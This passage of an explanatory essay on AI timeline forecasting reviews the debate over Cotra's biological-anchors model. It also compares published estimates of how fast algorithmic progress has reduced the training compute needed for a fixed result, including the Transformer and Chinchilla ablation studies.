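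A more damaging argument concerns algorithmic progress. If better methods only halve the compute requirement every two to three years, a developer using techniques from before the Transformer should have been able to match GPT-2 with about twice its compute. With the techniques of 2006, professional-level Go should have needed only 8 to 16 times as much compute as AlphaGo used. Yudkowsky found this absurd. In 2006 researchers could not yet train networks with many layers, and making shallow ones wider did little good. Nobody had run these experiments, but he had a fair point that a steady multiplier is a poor description of an invention that makes extra compute useful for the first time.

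Yudkowsky conceded that if biology gives no information about how much compute is needed, it cannot show that Cotra's date is too late. He therefore separated his claim that the calculation was uninformative from his belief, held on other grounds, that AI would come sooner. He also mentioned Platt's law, a half-joking rule that people always predict human-level AI in thirty years, as Cotra's median did.

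In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued that the method did not require a median near thirty years. His own median was forty years away, and several people who had drawn on the same report had medians of fifteen years or less. He was also more impressed than Yudkowsky by Moravec's 1988 forecast, which pointed to 2010. If transformative AI arrives within a few decades of that date, he argued, the forecast still did better than the common belief that nothing of the kind was in sight.

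Karnofsky's main defence was that the anchors give a soft upper bound on the date. If training a brain-sized network by brute force would work, then once some developer can afford it, someone will probably have done it or found a cheaper way. A new method can then only bring the date forward. Cotra had made the same argument in her report, so Yudkowsky's criticism is wrong to suggest that she overlooked new methods.

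The bound holds only if brute force would work, and Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagreed about whether it would. Yudkowsky suspected that a scaled-up version of GPT-3's exact design would level off at about the capability he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to that design probably could become transformative, given enough compute and decades of further work. Developers have since gone well beyond GPT-4 with large neural networks, which favours Karnofsky's view. But they have also changed the design and added new kinds of training, so nobody has tested Yudkowsky's exact claim.

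Defending the forecast as an upper bound makes it much less useful to someone who wants to know when to expect transformative AI, because a bound of 2050 would still be correct if the technology arrived in 2030. Cotra also recommended reading her probabilities as a rough central estimate, not only as a bound. She thought that obstacles such as a lack of suitable data, safety testing and regulation might cause delays that offset the chance of finding a route that needs less compute. Many forecasters now consider 2050 late for a central estimate.

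### Where the error came from

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares the forecast's inputs with what happened. It relies on John Crox's 2025 review of a successor model that Tom Davidson published in 2023. Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox took his figures for actual growth from Epoch AI. According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Their estimates of spending and hardware prices were close, but they did not account for training runs getting longer. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress. They assumed methods would become 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 3.0. With Epoch AI's figures, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030.

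Alexander concludes that the approach was sound but one bad parameter ruined the result. A simplified version of Cotra's model can test this. It starts with GPT-3 in 2020, ignores all the caps, and calculates when effective compute will have grown a hundred billion-fold, enough to reach the medium-horizon anchor.

| Yearly growth | Compute | Efficiency | Effective compute | Anchor reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
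| Cotra's long-run assumptions | 1.9× | 1.3× | 2.5× | 2048 |
| Only efficiency corrected | 1.9× | 3.0× | 5.6× | 2035 |
| Only compute corrected | 3.6× | 1.3× | 4.8× | 2036 |
| Both corrected | 3.6× | 3.0× | 10.8× | 2031 |

The first row comes close to Cotra's original median and the last to Crox's recalculation, so the simplification loses little. The middle rows show that more than one parameter was wrong. Correcting efficiency moves the date the most, but correcting the growth of compute moves it almost as far. Alexander attributes about three-quarters of the error, on a logarithmic scale, to efficiency, because he credits Cotra with faster growth in compute than her long-run assumptions imply. Part of the difference may be that she expected a rapid increase in spending before 2025, which the table leaves out.

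The anchors affected the forecast less. Alexander reports that the estimates barely change if the only anchor kept is the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. With effective compute growing 10.8-fold a year, a thousandfold error in the compute required moves the date by only about three years.

The corrected model has not been proven right, since transformative AI has not arrived. Alexander tests it by comparing its forecast of 2030 with what well-informed people now expect. The two agree, but those people have seen many of the same trends in compute, so their expectations are not fully independent evidence.

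*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) rejects Alexander's verdict and blames the method. According to the essay, multiplying rough guesses together works only if each is off by a small factor, and Cotra was guessing at quantities that nobody understood. Averaging over several anchors hides this problem instead of solving it. The essay's main example is the evolution anchor, because it argues that the computation done by nematodes has no bearing on how humans evolved. Dropping that anchor would barely change the forecast date, but its inclusion is a reason to distrust the reasoning behind the others.

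The essay also disputes Alexander's view that no paradigm shift has occurred. It counts reasoning models as the kind of shift Yudkowsky warned about, because they let capability rise faster than training compute. Alexander regards their arrival as too small a change to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. One commenter on the essay also defends Cotra, arguing that extra inference soon costs more than hiring a person to do the work.

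This second dispute is partly about how to classify the same progress. When a new method reduces the training compute needed for a given result, researchers who later measure the trend will record faster algorithmic progress, whether or not anyone calls the method a new paradigm. A paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky expected can therefore appear in Alexander's comparison as a parameter that Cotra set too low. For a forecaster, the important question is whether anyone could have known the rate beforehand. In 2020 Cotra had one main study to go on, which covered image recognition.

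That is a problem for any forecast based on compute, but it does not make compute useless. Cotra was right to expect that developers would keep spending more on training and that this would keep producing better models, which many people doubted in 2020. But she was too certain about how compute converts to capability. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out two years after the report appeared that she had given hardware prices and efficiency one fixed trend each, when she should have used a range of possible trends that could change over time. In the simplified model, varying efficiency alone from 1.3 to 3.0 moves the date from 2048 to 2035. Cotra had put only about a 15% chance on 2036 or earlier.

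Later forecasters have kept much of her structure. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that both Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE took the compute requirement from her method. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* replaces the biological anchors with a bound derived from scaling laws, which answers the objection to using brains. But algorithmic progress is still one of the model's four inputs, and an error in the rate of that progress still compounds every year.

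## How fast the compute for a fixed result has fallen

Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress from *AI and Efficiency*, a blog post that OpenAI published in 2020. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) describes the full study. Two years after Hernandez and Amodei measured how much compute developers used, Hernandez and Brown measured how much it took to reach a fixed result.

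### Image recognition from 2012 to 2019

The fixed result was AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet's five best guesses included the correct label for 79.1% of the photographs. Hernandez and Brown trained later image classifiers from scratch, mostly using public code with its suggested settings, and noted when each one matched that score. They calculated the training compute by multiplying the FLOP per photograph by the number of photographs in one pass through the collection and by the number of passes needed to reach that score.

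| Model | Date | Saving from fewer passes | Saving in FLOP per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 3.8× | 5.5× | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

GoogLeNet needed more arithmetic per pass than AlexNet but learned in an eleventh of the passes. EfficientNet reduced both and needed 44 times less compute in total. Over the seven years, the compute required halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year. Moore's law gives only an 11-fold gain over the same period. The algorithmic and hardware gains multiply, so training a classifier as good as AlexNet became roughly 480 times cheaper.

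The figure of 44 depends on some small choices. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold, which changes the yearly rate very little. The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters, matters more. Hernandez and Brown lowered it smoothly for the later models instead of in sudden drops. This often made a model look two to four times as efficient at reaching AlexNet's score, with no meaningful change in its final accuracy. A fourfold difference would bring 44 down to 11, the same as Moore's law.

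Other tasks gave different rates. The compute needed to match ResNet-50, a more accurate classifier from 2015, halved every 17 months. In translation, the Transformer beat a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute. OpenAI retrained its program for the video game Dota 2 to a higher standard with a fifth of the compute, three months after the original. The faster rates each come from comparing just two systems over a shorter period, so they are weaker evidence of a trend.

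OpenAI warned that it had few data points, all from tasks in which researchers had invested heavily, and it declined to say whether the trend would continue. It counted only the final training run, which leaves out the compute some developers use to search automatically through many candidate designs. The method also cannot measure the arrival of a new capability. Before AlexNet, no practical amount of compute would have produced its accuracy, so there is no earlier figure to compare with. OpenAI thought such new capabilities were a larger part of progress than the later reductions in compute.

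### Lines through the cheapest models

Retraining frontier language models in the same way would be very expensive, so researchers have mostly used published records. For each model, they need an estimate of training compute, a measure of capability and a release date.

The simplest method is to choose a score, go through the models in order of release, and keep each one that reaches the score with less training compute than any before it. The slope of a straight line fitted to these models, with compute on a logarithmic scale, gives the yearly rate of decline. If the lowest training compute used to reach the score fell from 10^25 FLOP one year to 10^24 FLOP the next, the rate would be a tenfold reduction per year.

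This measures catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a result some model has already reached. Catching up can be easier than reaching the result first. For example, a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, but Epoch AI points out that this does not help anyone surpass the strongest model available.

The trend lines are usually fitted to only a handful of models, so one unusual model can produce an implausible rate of decline. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. Grok 4 probably just used an unusually large amount of compute for its level of performance.

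Epoch AI's literature survey includes a 2025 estimate by Aaron Scher, who used models released between 2023 and 2025 to fit trends in the compute needed to reach many different scores. The median trend is a 16-fold fall per year, though one is 30,000-fold, and an average weighted by Scher's confidence in each trend is almost 60-fold. Scher also considered other evidence and guessed that the rate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 200. Ho and colleagues (2025), who built the scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, tried the same method as a check. They got a median of about 10-fold a year and a range from 2 to 400, and considered the method unreliable.

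### Fitting compute, date and capability together

A statistical model can use every system in the data, including those that set no record. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, began with the Chinchilla formula for the loss. They assumed that better methods make each parameter (N) and each training token (D) worth more over time:

effective parameters = N × e^(n × t)

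effective data = D × e^(d × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and n and d are rates of improvement estimated from the data. A recent model can therefore match an older one with more parameters and more training data at predicting text. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so when model size and the amount of training data are fixed, effective compute grows at the rate n + d.

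Ho and colleagues collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with their losses on three standard collections of text. Their main fit used at most three models from any one paper. They compared about 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months. This means it falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which most people round to 3. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a factor of 1.8 to 6.3 a year. Epoch AI reports that a later recalculation with updated data widened the interval to a factor of 1.5 to 64 a year.

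Projected from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies that better methods had the same effect as using about 22,000 times more compute. Ho and colleagues (2024) never observed a compute reduction that large between two models in their data. Observing one would have required training an early design with more compute than anyone would have used on it.

Ho and colleagues (2025) replaced the loss with their capability scale:

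capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The variable k measures how much capability rises with more compute, and b measures the quality of a developer's methods. The average k across the three Llama families is 0.168. Using this value to calculate b for every model shows that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. To match that gain through compute alone, a developer would need e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, times as much compute each year.

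The estimated rate depends heavily on k, which differs between the Llama families. Llama 2 has the highest k, 0.20, which gives a rate of 4, and Llama 3.1 has the lowest, 0.12, which gives 20. A lower k gives a higher rate because if compute raises capability less, better methods must explain more of the improvement. The central estimate of 6 depends on only twelve models, four from each family. It rises to 9 if the models chosen at each date are the ones with the best methods instead of the most capable ones.

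Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a measure closer to practical work, the time horizon. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, the time horizon grows in proportion to training compute raised to the power 0.454.

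From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. If time horizon scales with effective compute to the power 0.454, that growth requires about 14 times more effective compute each year. If training compute grew fourfold, better methods must have supplied the remaining factor of about 3.4. Whitfill and colleagues calculate a factor of 3.5, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 37. They warn that two model families may not represent other models, and their data show some levelling off among the largest models. If the exponent is lower at the frontier, the true rate of algorithmic progress is higher than these estimates.

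*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, tracks the falling price of reaching a fixed benchmark score with models that anyone can download, since competition keeps the price of running them close to cost. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, the remaining drop is about 3-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with a separate finding that better models raised energy efficiency 3.1-fold, but that gain took from 2023 to 2025, so the two rates are less close than they seem.

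Price is also an indirect measure of training compute. Hernandez and Brown noted that entrants in a public contest cut the cost of training a classifier to ResNet-50's accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year. The FLOP needed to reach that accuracy fell only tenfold in over four years. Cheaper cloud services, newer chips and better utilisation account for much of the difference.

| Source | Method | Data | Yearly gain | Interval |
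|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Statistical model | Loss of 231 models, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Statistical model, with k from Llama families | Combined benchmark scores | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Lines through the cheapest models | Combined benchmark scores | 10× | 2–400× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Ordinary regression | Combined benchmark scores | 20× | 7–40× |
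| Scher | Lines through the cheapest models | Benchmark scores, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 2–200× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Statistical model | Time horizons, two model families | 3.5× | 1.9–37× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price decline divided by hardware price decline | Downloadable models, 2024–2025 | 3× | none given |

Some of the intervals are 95% confidence intervals, Scher's is a personal judgement, and the range from 2 to 400 covers the results at different capability levels.

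The estimates differ partly because they measure different things, so they could all be accurate. The 2024 figure is based on how well models predict text after pre-training, with data ending in 2023. The higher figures are based on benchmark scores of more recent models, many of which gained much of their ability from post-training.

The disagreement matters for forecasts. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) modelled whether AI could speed up AI research enough for progress to accelerate without more compute or more researchers. This happened in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of the efficiency rate differed by a factor of about ten, more than for any other input to the model.

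### Two models with the same compute

GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released for download in August 2025, allow a more direct comparison because each took roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The newer model scores much higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

Epoch AI converted the difference in score into compute by plotting MMLU scores against pre-training compute for OpenAI's earlier GPT models, leaving out reasoning models. The trend gives the compute that the older methods would need to match gpt-oss-20b. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for the same score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 a year, which compounds to a factor of about 40 to 4,000 over a little more than five years. The older methods would have needed somewhere between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP.

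This comparison understates the saving in one way and overstates it in another. The later GPT models on the trend line were built with better methods as well as more compute, so the line is too steep and underestimates how much compute older methods would need to match the newer model's score. However, gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, so it uses more compute on each answer than GPT-3 did. Some of its advantage comes from this extra inference compute and would disappear if both models had to answer immediately.

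### What could bias the estimates

Missing compute figures can bias a trend in either direction. Suppose an inefficient model is the first in the data to reach some score, and a more efficient model from the same time is left out because its compute is unknown. The trend line then starts too high and falls too steeply. If the missing efficient model came at the end of the period instead, the line would be too flat.

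Statistical models such as that of Ho and colleagues (2024) also assume that every developer has equally good methods on a given date. A comparison in the comments on Steven Byrnes's essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) shows that this assumption can be badly wrong. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, used about a tenth as much compute as two families of models from 2023, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, to match their results on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Under that assumption, the comparison would imply that methods had become ten times worse in two years. Byrnes suspects that Gopher's training data were better, because they included about twenty times as much text from books.

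Parker Whitfill has argued that these differences between developers could make the true growth rate as much as nine times slower than the 2024 estimate. They could also make it faster. Epoch AI's newsletter, whose author led the 2024 study, calls Whitfill's argument potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

Other omissions tend to make progress look faster than it is. Researchers usually count only the tested model's own compute, even if a larger model wrote some of its training data. Ho and colleagues (2025) dropped such distilled models from their main analysis, but may have missed some because developers do not always disclose how they trained a model. Researchers also tend to leave out post-training compute, even though the scores reflect its benefits. These studies do not count inference compute either, although reasoning models rely on it.

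Tuning to benchmarks also biases the estimated rates upward, because developers in 2020 could not tune a model to a test that did not yet exist. Epoch AI's newsletter says this makes fast rates only slightly more doubtful, because models that do well on tests also tend to improve elsewhere.

Estimates that use only the loss after pre-training have the opposite problem, because they miss gains from post-training, which can be large. According to Epoch AI's survey, early reasoning models needed roughly a tenth of the training compute to reach a given score on some science and mathematics benchmarks. A rate of 3 is therefore probably too low for the ability of finished models, and Scher's higher figures are probably too high. The range is wide, but in nearly all the estimates the compute needed for a fixed result falls by more than half each year.

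### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts that models have become much better for a given amount of compute, but he disputes the idea that a steady stream of better learning algorithms is responsible. Three well-known estimates seem to support that idea: the halving time of about eight months in the 2024 study, Amodei's guess of a fourfold yearly gain, and the threefold yearly gain in *The Price of Progress*. Byrnes thinks they agree by coincidence, because each has a different explanation.

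He thinks that the Transformer made a huge difference and that Chinchilla's better balance of parameters and data also mattered. He estimates that all other changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have together cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten, or about 30% a year. That includes a factor of two or three from models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, less than 1.5 from five smaller changes, and perhaps two from others that nobody has measured.

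*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, found that the largest savings from better algorithms grow with the amount of compute used. Byrnes argues that this explains the eight-month figure. If the Transformer saves ten times more compute in a larger 2025 run than in a 2018 run, the trend between those years will show tenfold progress even if nobody improved the algorithm.

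Amodei's figure seems to Byrnes to count some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and problems connecting them lower its utilisation from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then bring utilisation back to 60%. If the company records a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also counts all the new chips at 60% utilisation, it has counted the same improvement twice. Byrnes also thinks prices have fallen mainly because companies can distil ever-better large models into small, cheap ones.

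Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Nanochat matches the 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, and costs $73 to train instead of about $43,000. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from better use of the hardware, 5 from learning algorithms and 8 from better data. Only the last two reduce the FLOP needed. Together they give a factor of 40 over seven years, or about 1.7 times a year, the same as OpenAI's rate for image recognition. But the split is a guess, and Byrnes says he did not examine it closely.

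Byrnes argues carefully but says he has no experience training language models, and several readers disputed his argument. One listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V3, that the experiment had not tested. One of these, a training method called Muon, by itself supposedly halves the compute required. Gundlach replied that the experiment was meant to explain progress only up to mid-2023. Byrnes's allowance of a factor of two for other changes may therefore be too small for the years since.

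Another reader defended the 2024 estimate because its data include many Transformers of different sizes and dates. If later Transformers were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the fit should have shown no progress among them. Ho and colleagues (2024) tested whether progress slowed after the start of 2018 and found that, if anything, it was slightly faster. However, more than half of their models were not Transformers, and later models tended to use more compute. When they fitted the Transformers separately, the result was too noisy to be useful, so the data cannot settle whether later Transformers were better for the same compute.

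Byrnes is also too hard on Amodei. Amodei gave a yearly rate of progress of 1.68-fold for the years before 2020 and fourfold for 2025. If the rate rose smoothly from one to the other over seven years, the total would be about 800-fold. Byrnes gets about 16,000-fold, which he finds absurd, because he applies the fourfold rate to all seven years.

The more important reply to Byrnes is that better data and post-training also reduce the compute needed for a given ability. He puts them in separate categories, which makes sense for measuring how much the learning algorithm has improved, but they still count toward the total saving. His argument therefore changes the explanation of the yearly rate more than the rate itself. The explanation still matters for forecasts, because a saving that comes mainly from larger training runs could stop when the runs stop growing.

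An early 2026 issue of Epoch AI's newsletter accepts part of this. Its author now thinks that better data and a few changes that work best at large scale probably explain much of the measured progress. He also notes that capability improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data can probably explain that improvement, which is hard to attribute to changes that save more compute in larger runs.

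### How much growth comes from better methods

The part that better methods play in the growth of effective compute is again a share of the logarithm:

share from better methods = ln(efficiency growth) ÷ [ln(efficiency growth) + ln(compute growth)]

When training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows threefold, better methods account for ln 3 ÷ ln 15, or 41%, of the combined growth, measured in logarithms. If efficiency grows tenfold, they account for 59%. The two contribute equally if efficiency also grows fivefold.

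| Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Share from better methods | Compute needed for the same result after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7× | 8.5× | 25% | 1/5 |
| 3× | 15× | 41% | 1/27 |
| 6× | 30× | 53% | 1/216 |
| 10× | 50× | 59% | 1/1,000 |
| 20× | 100× | 65% | 1/8,000 |

The share of growth that comes from better methods varies much less than the last column. It is roughly half whether methods improve threefold or tenfold a year. But after three years, a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP using about 4 × 10^23 FLOP at the threefold rate, or 10^22 at the tenfold rate. The uncertainty therefore matters much more for a fixed limit on compute than for a rough account of where progress came from.

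Better methods accounted for a smaller share of the growth in effective compute in earlier periods. Hernandez and Brown estimated that effective compute for the largest experiments grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in OpenAI's 2018 chart by a 25-fold gain in efficiency, so better methods supplied about 20% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. For language models from 2014 to 2023, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that training compute grew about a million-fold and that better methods gave a further 22,000-fold gain, so better methods supplied about 42% on the same scale.

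They also estimated how much each factor contributed to the improvement in prediction, by averaging what it adds when the factors are combined in different orders. By that measure, larger models and more data supplied 60 to 95% of the improvement, and better methods 5 to 40%. Each factor's share depends on whether one divides up effective compute or the improvement in prediction.

These shares don't show what would happen if compute stopped growing, because researchers need compute to find and test better methods. Whitfill and colleagues built a model in which the compute available for experiments is the only limit on algorithmic progress. In that model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizons. When they added human researchers and let their number keep growing as before, halving compute growth still slowed the growth of time horizons by about 45%.

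## An experiment on where the efficiency gains came from

Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that by 2023 better methods had given the same benefit as using 22,000 times more compute, but their statistical fit can't show which methods were responsible. To find out, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT trained small language models with old and new components and compared the compute each needed to reach the same loss. They reported the results in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025, later revised).

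### Removing innovations one at a time

An ablation takes one component out of a working system, or swaps in an older version, to find out how much that component contributes. Gundlach and colleagues started from a small modern Transformer and varied five things:

- the activation function, a simple formula applied to each unit's output
- the positional encoding, which tells the model the order of the tokens
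- normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range
- the schedule for the learning rate
- the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes to the parameters

Most of these changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Normalising before each layer instead of after it reduced it by a factor of 1.87, and replacing an older optimiser with AdamW reduced it by a factor of 1.67. The common learning-rate schedules differed by less than 5%.

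The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results, including the switch from an older design to the Transformer, gives a predicted 21.7-fold saving, but Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold saving when they made all the changes together. Two changes may fix the same problem, such as unstable training, in which case the second adds little. Multiplying savings from separate papers is therefore likely to overstate the total.

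Three other improvements were hard to test in such small models, so the paper uses estimates from earlier studies. Mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token, reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 2. Better training data reduce it by a factor of up to 3, and better ways of dividing text into tokens by about 1.7. Even with all three included, the total efficiency gain is only about a factor of 80, which leaves a factor of 275 unexplained.

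### What the Transformer changed

Before 2017, the leading language models were mostly LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory at each step, so it can use only what that memory retains from earlier sentences. The Transformer's attention mechanism instead lets each token draw directly on every earlier one. The Transformer can also process all the tokens of a training text at once, which makes fuller use of the chips. However, the work of comparing tokens grows with the square of the text's length.

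Gundlach and colleagues counted FLOP, so their comparison leaves out the benefit of keeping chips busier. They trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. At 40 tokens per parameter, the 6ND rule puts the Transformer runs between about 6 × 10^14 and 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The largest used less than a millionth of GPT-3's training compute.

The reducible loss, meaning the part above a floor of 1.9, fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for the Transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is training compute. Ten times the compute removes 19% of the Transformer's reducible loss but only 14% of the LSTM's, so the gap widens as the models grow. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match a Transformer with a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to match one with a loss of 4.4.

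Because this gap widens, the Transformer is a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its saving grows with the compute used. The smaller changes did not show this pattern, since a "Retro Transformer" with four components put back to early versions improved with compute at almost the same rate as the modern one.

### Extending the curve to large models

The first version of the paper places a loss of 5.3 at about 10^15 FLOP for a Transformer, and a loss of 4.4 then falls at about 3 × 10^16. Over that 30-fold increase in compute, the saving grows 3.7-fold, which implies an exponent of about 0.39. The two loss curves give the same number, since 0.093 / 0.067 − 1 = 0.39. As a formula:

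saving ≈ 7.9 × (C / 10^15)^0.39

C is now the Transformer's training compute, and the saving is how many times more compute an LSTM would need. The table shows how the saving changes if the exponent is slightly different.

| Exponent | Saving at 3 × 10^16 FLOP | Saving at 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 22× | 2,000× |
| 0.35 | 26× | 5,000× |
| 0.39 | 30× | 10,000× |
| 0.42 | 33× | 18,000× |

The rows differ by half at the scale of the experiment and by a factor of nine at 10^23 FLOP, where lowering the exponent from 0.39 to 0.35 halves the saving. If the 7.9-fold saving applies at 10^16 FLOP instead of 10^15, the saving at every larger scale falls by a factor of 2.5. The paper's own curves give smaller savings than this formula, including a 77-fold saving at the compute levels of 2017.

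The paper's revision illustrates this sensitivity. In the first version, the two measured savings were 6.3-fold and 26-fold, which imply an exponent of 0.42. The revision changed them only slightly, to 7.9-fold and 29-fold, but the estimated saving from the Transformer in 2023 fell by about half, from 725-fold to 352-fold.

The central row also implies that an LSTM would need about 10^27 FLOP, twice the compute used to train Grok 4, to match the newer design at 10^23 FLOP. The saving is an estimate of how far the LSTM would have fallen behind, and it will never be measured directly because nobody would train such a model.

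Real systems from 2017 can be used to check part of the curve. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compares the original Transformer with earlier translation systems. The smaller Transformer used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP and beat a system that had used 7.7 × 10^19, a 23-fold saving. The larger one matched a system that had used 52 times as much compute, though that system was an ensemble of several models, which takes a lot of compute for the accuracy it adds. These savings are somewhat below the 77-fold that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate for 2017. They support a large gain from the Transformer at that scale, but they can't confirm how the gain grows over the next four orders of magnitude of compute.

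### What the Chinchilla rebalancing changed

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. Under their formula, a developer with ten times the compute should use 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as many tokens. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that both should grow about 3.2-fold.

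With 10^23 FLOP, the older advice gives a model of 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives 29 billion parameters and 580 billion tokens. The first model is far too large for the amount of its training text, and it uses more compute to process each token.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated this saving instead of measuring it. They assumed that the Chinchilla formula is correct and worked out how much compute a developer would waste by following the older advice. The saving from rebalancing grows from only 1.1-fold at 10^18 FLOP to 1.2-fold at 10^20, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 7-fold at 10^23. This improvement also depends on scale, although it changes only how developers divide their compute, not the model's design.

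The calculation uses the original Chinchilla fit, including the mistake that Besiroglu and colleagues later found. Correcting the formula reduces the compute saving at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP from 3.7-fold to about 2.4-fold. The calculation also assumes that developers followed the older advice until 2022 and then switched. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many models, nobody outside the company knows which advice the developer followed.

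### From 3,360 to 22,000

To compare their results with the 2024 estimate, Gundlach and colleagues extended all the savings to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023:

352 (LSTM to Transformer) × 3.7 (rebalancing) × 2.6 (smaller changes) ≈ 3,360

The rounded factors multiply to slightly more. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent improvements supply 88% of the total.

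The 22,000-fold gain is still 6.5 times larger than this total. The total leaves out better data and tokenisation because their savings are so uncertain. Together they might contribute a factor of up to 5, which would close most of the gap. The 22,000-fold figure may also be too high. Correcting for the differences between developers that Parker Whitfill pointed out could by itself lower it by a factor of more than 6.5.

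However, the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because other reasonable assumptions would have produced very different totals, ranging from 485 to 35,860 in the paper's sensitivity checks. The total also depends on which model's training compute represents 2023. GPT-4 was trained on about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 1,500 times more than the typical notable model of that year. At that scale, an exponent of 0.39 would make the Transformer's saving 17 times larger and raise the total well above 22,000. The experiment therefore shows only that a few scale-dependent improvements could explain most of the measured progress.

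### Why compute and methods are hard to separate

Byrnes argued that larger runs alone can look like algorithmic progress, and the exponent shows how large this effect could be. The training compute of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so the Transformer's saving over the LSTM would have grown by 4.1^0.39, or 1.7-fold, each year without any further invention. An analyst who compared each new model with an LSTM would count that growth as progress, but one who compared it with the previous year's Transformer would not. A yearly rate of progress therefore means little unless the older method used for comparison is specified.

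This also undermines the usual calculation of effective compute, which treats compute and efficiency as independent. If the efficiency gain is proportional to C^0.39, then effective compute, measured in LSTM terms, is proportional to C^1.39, so ten times the training compute gives about 25 times the effective compute. There is no unique way to divide that factor of 25 between chips and the Transformer, because the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. A forecaster who expects compute growth to slow should therefore also lower their forecast of algorithmic progress, even before considering that researchers will have less compute for experiments.

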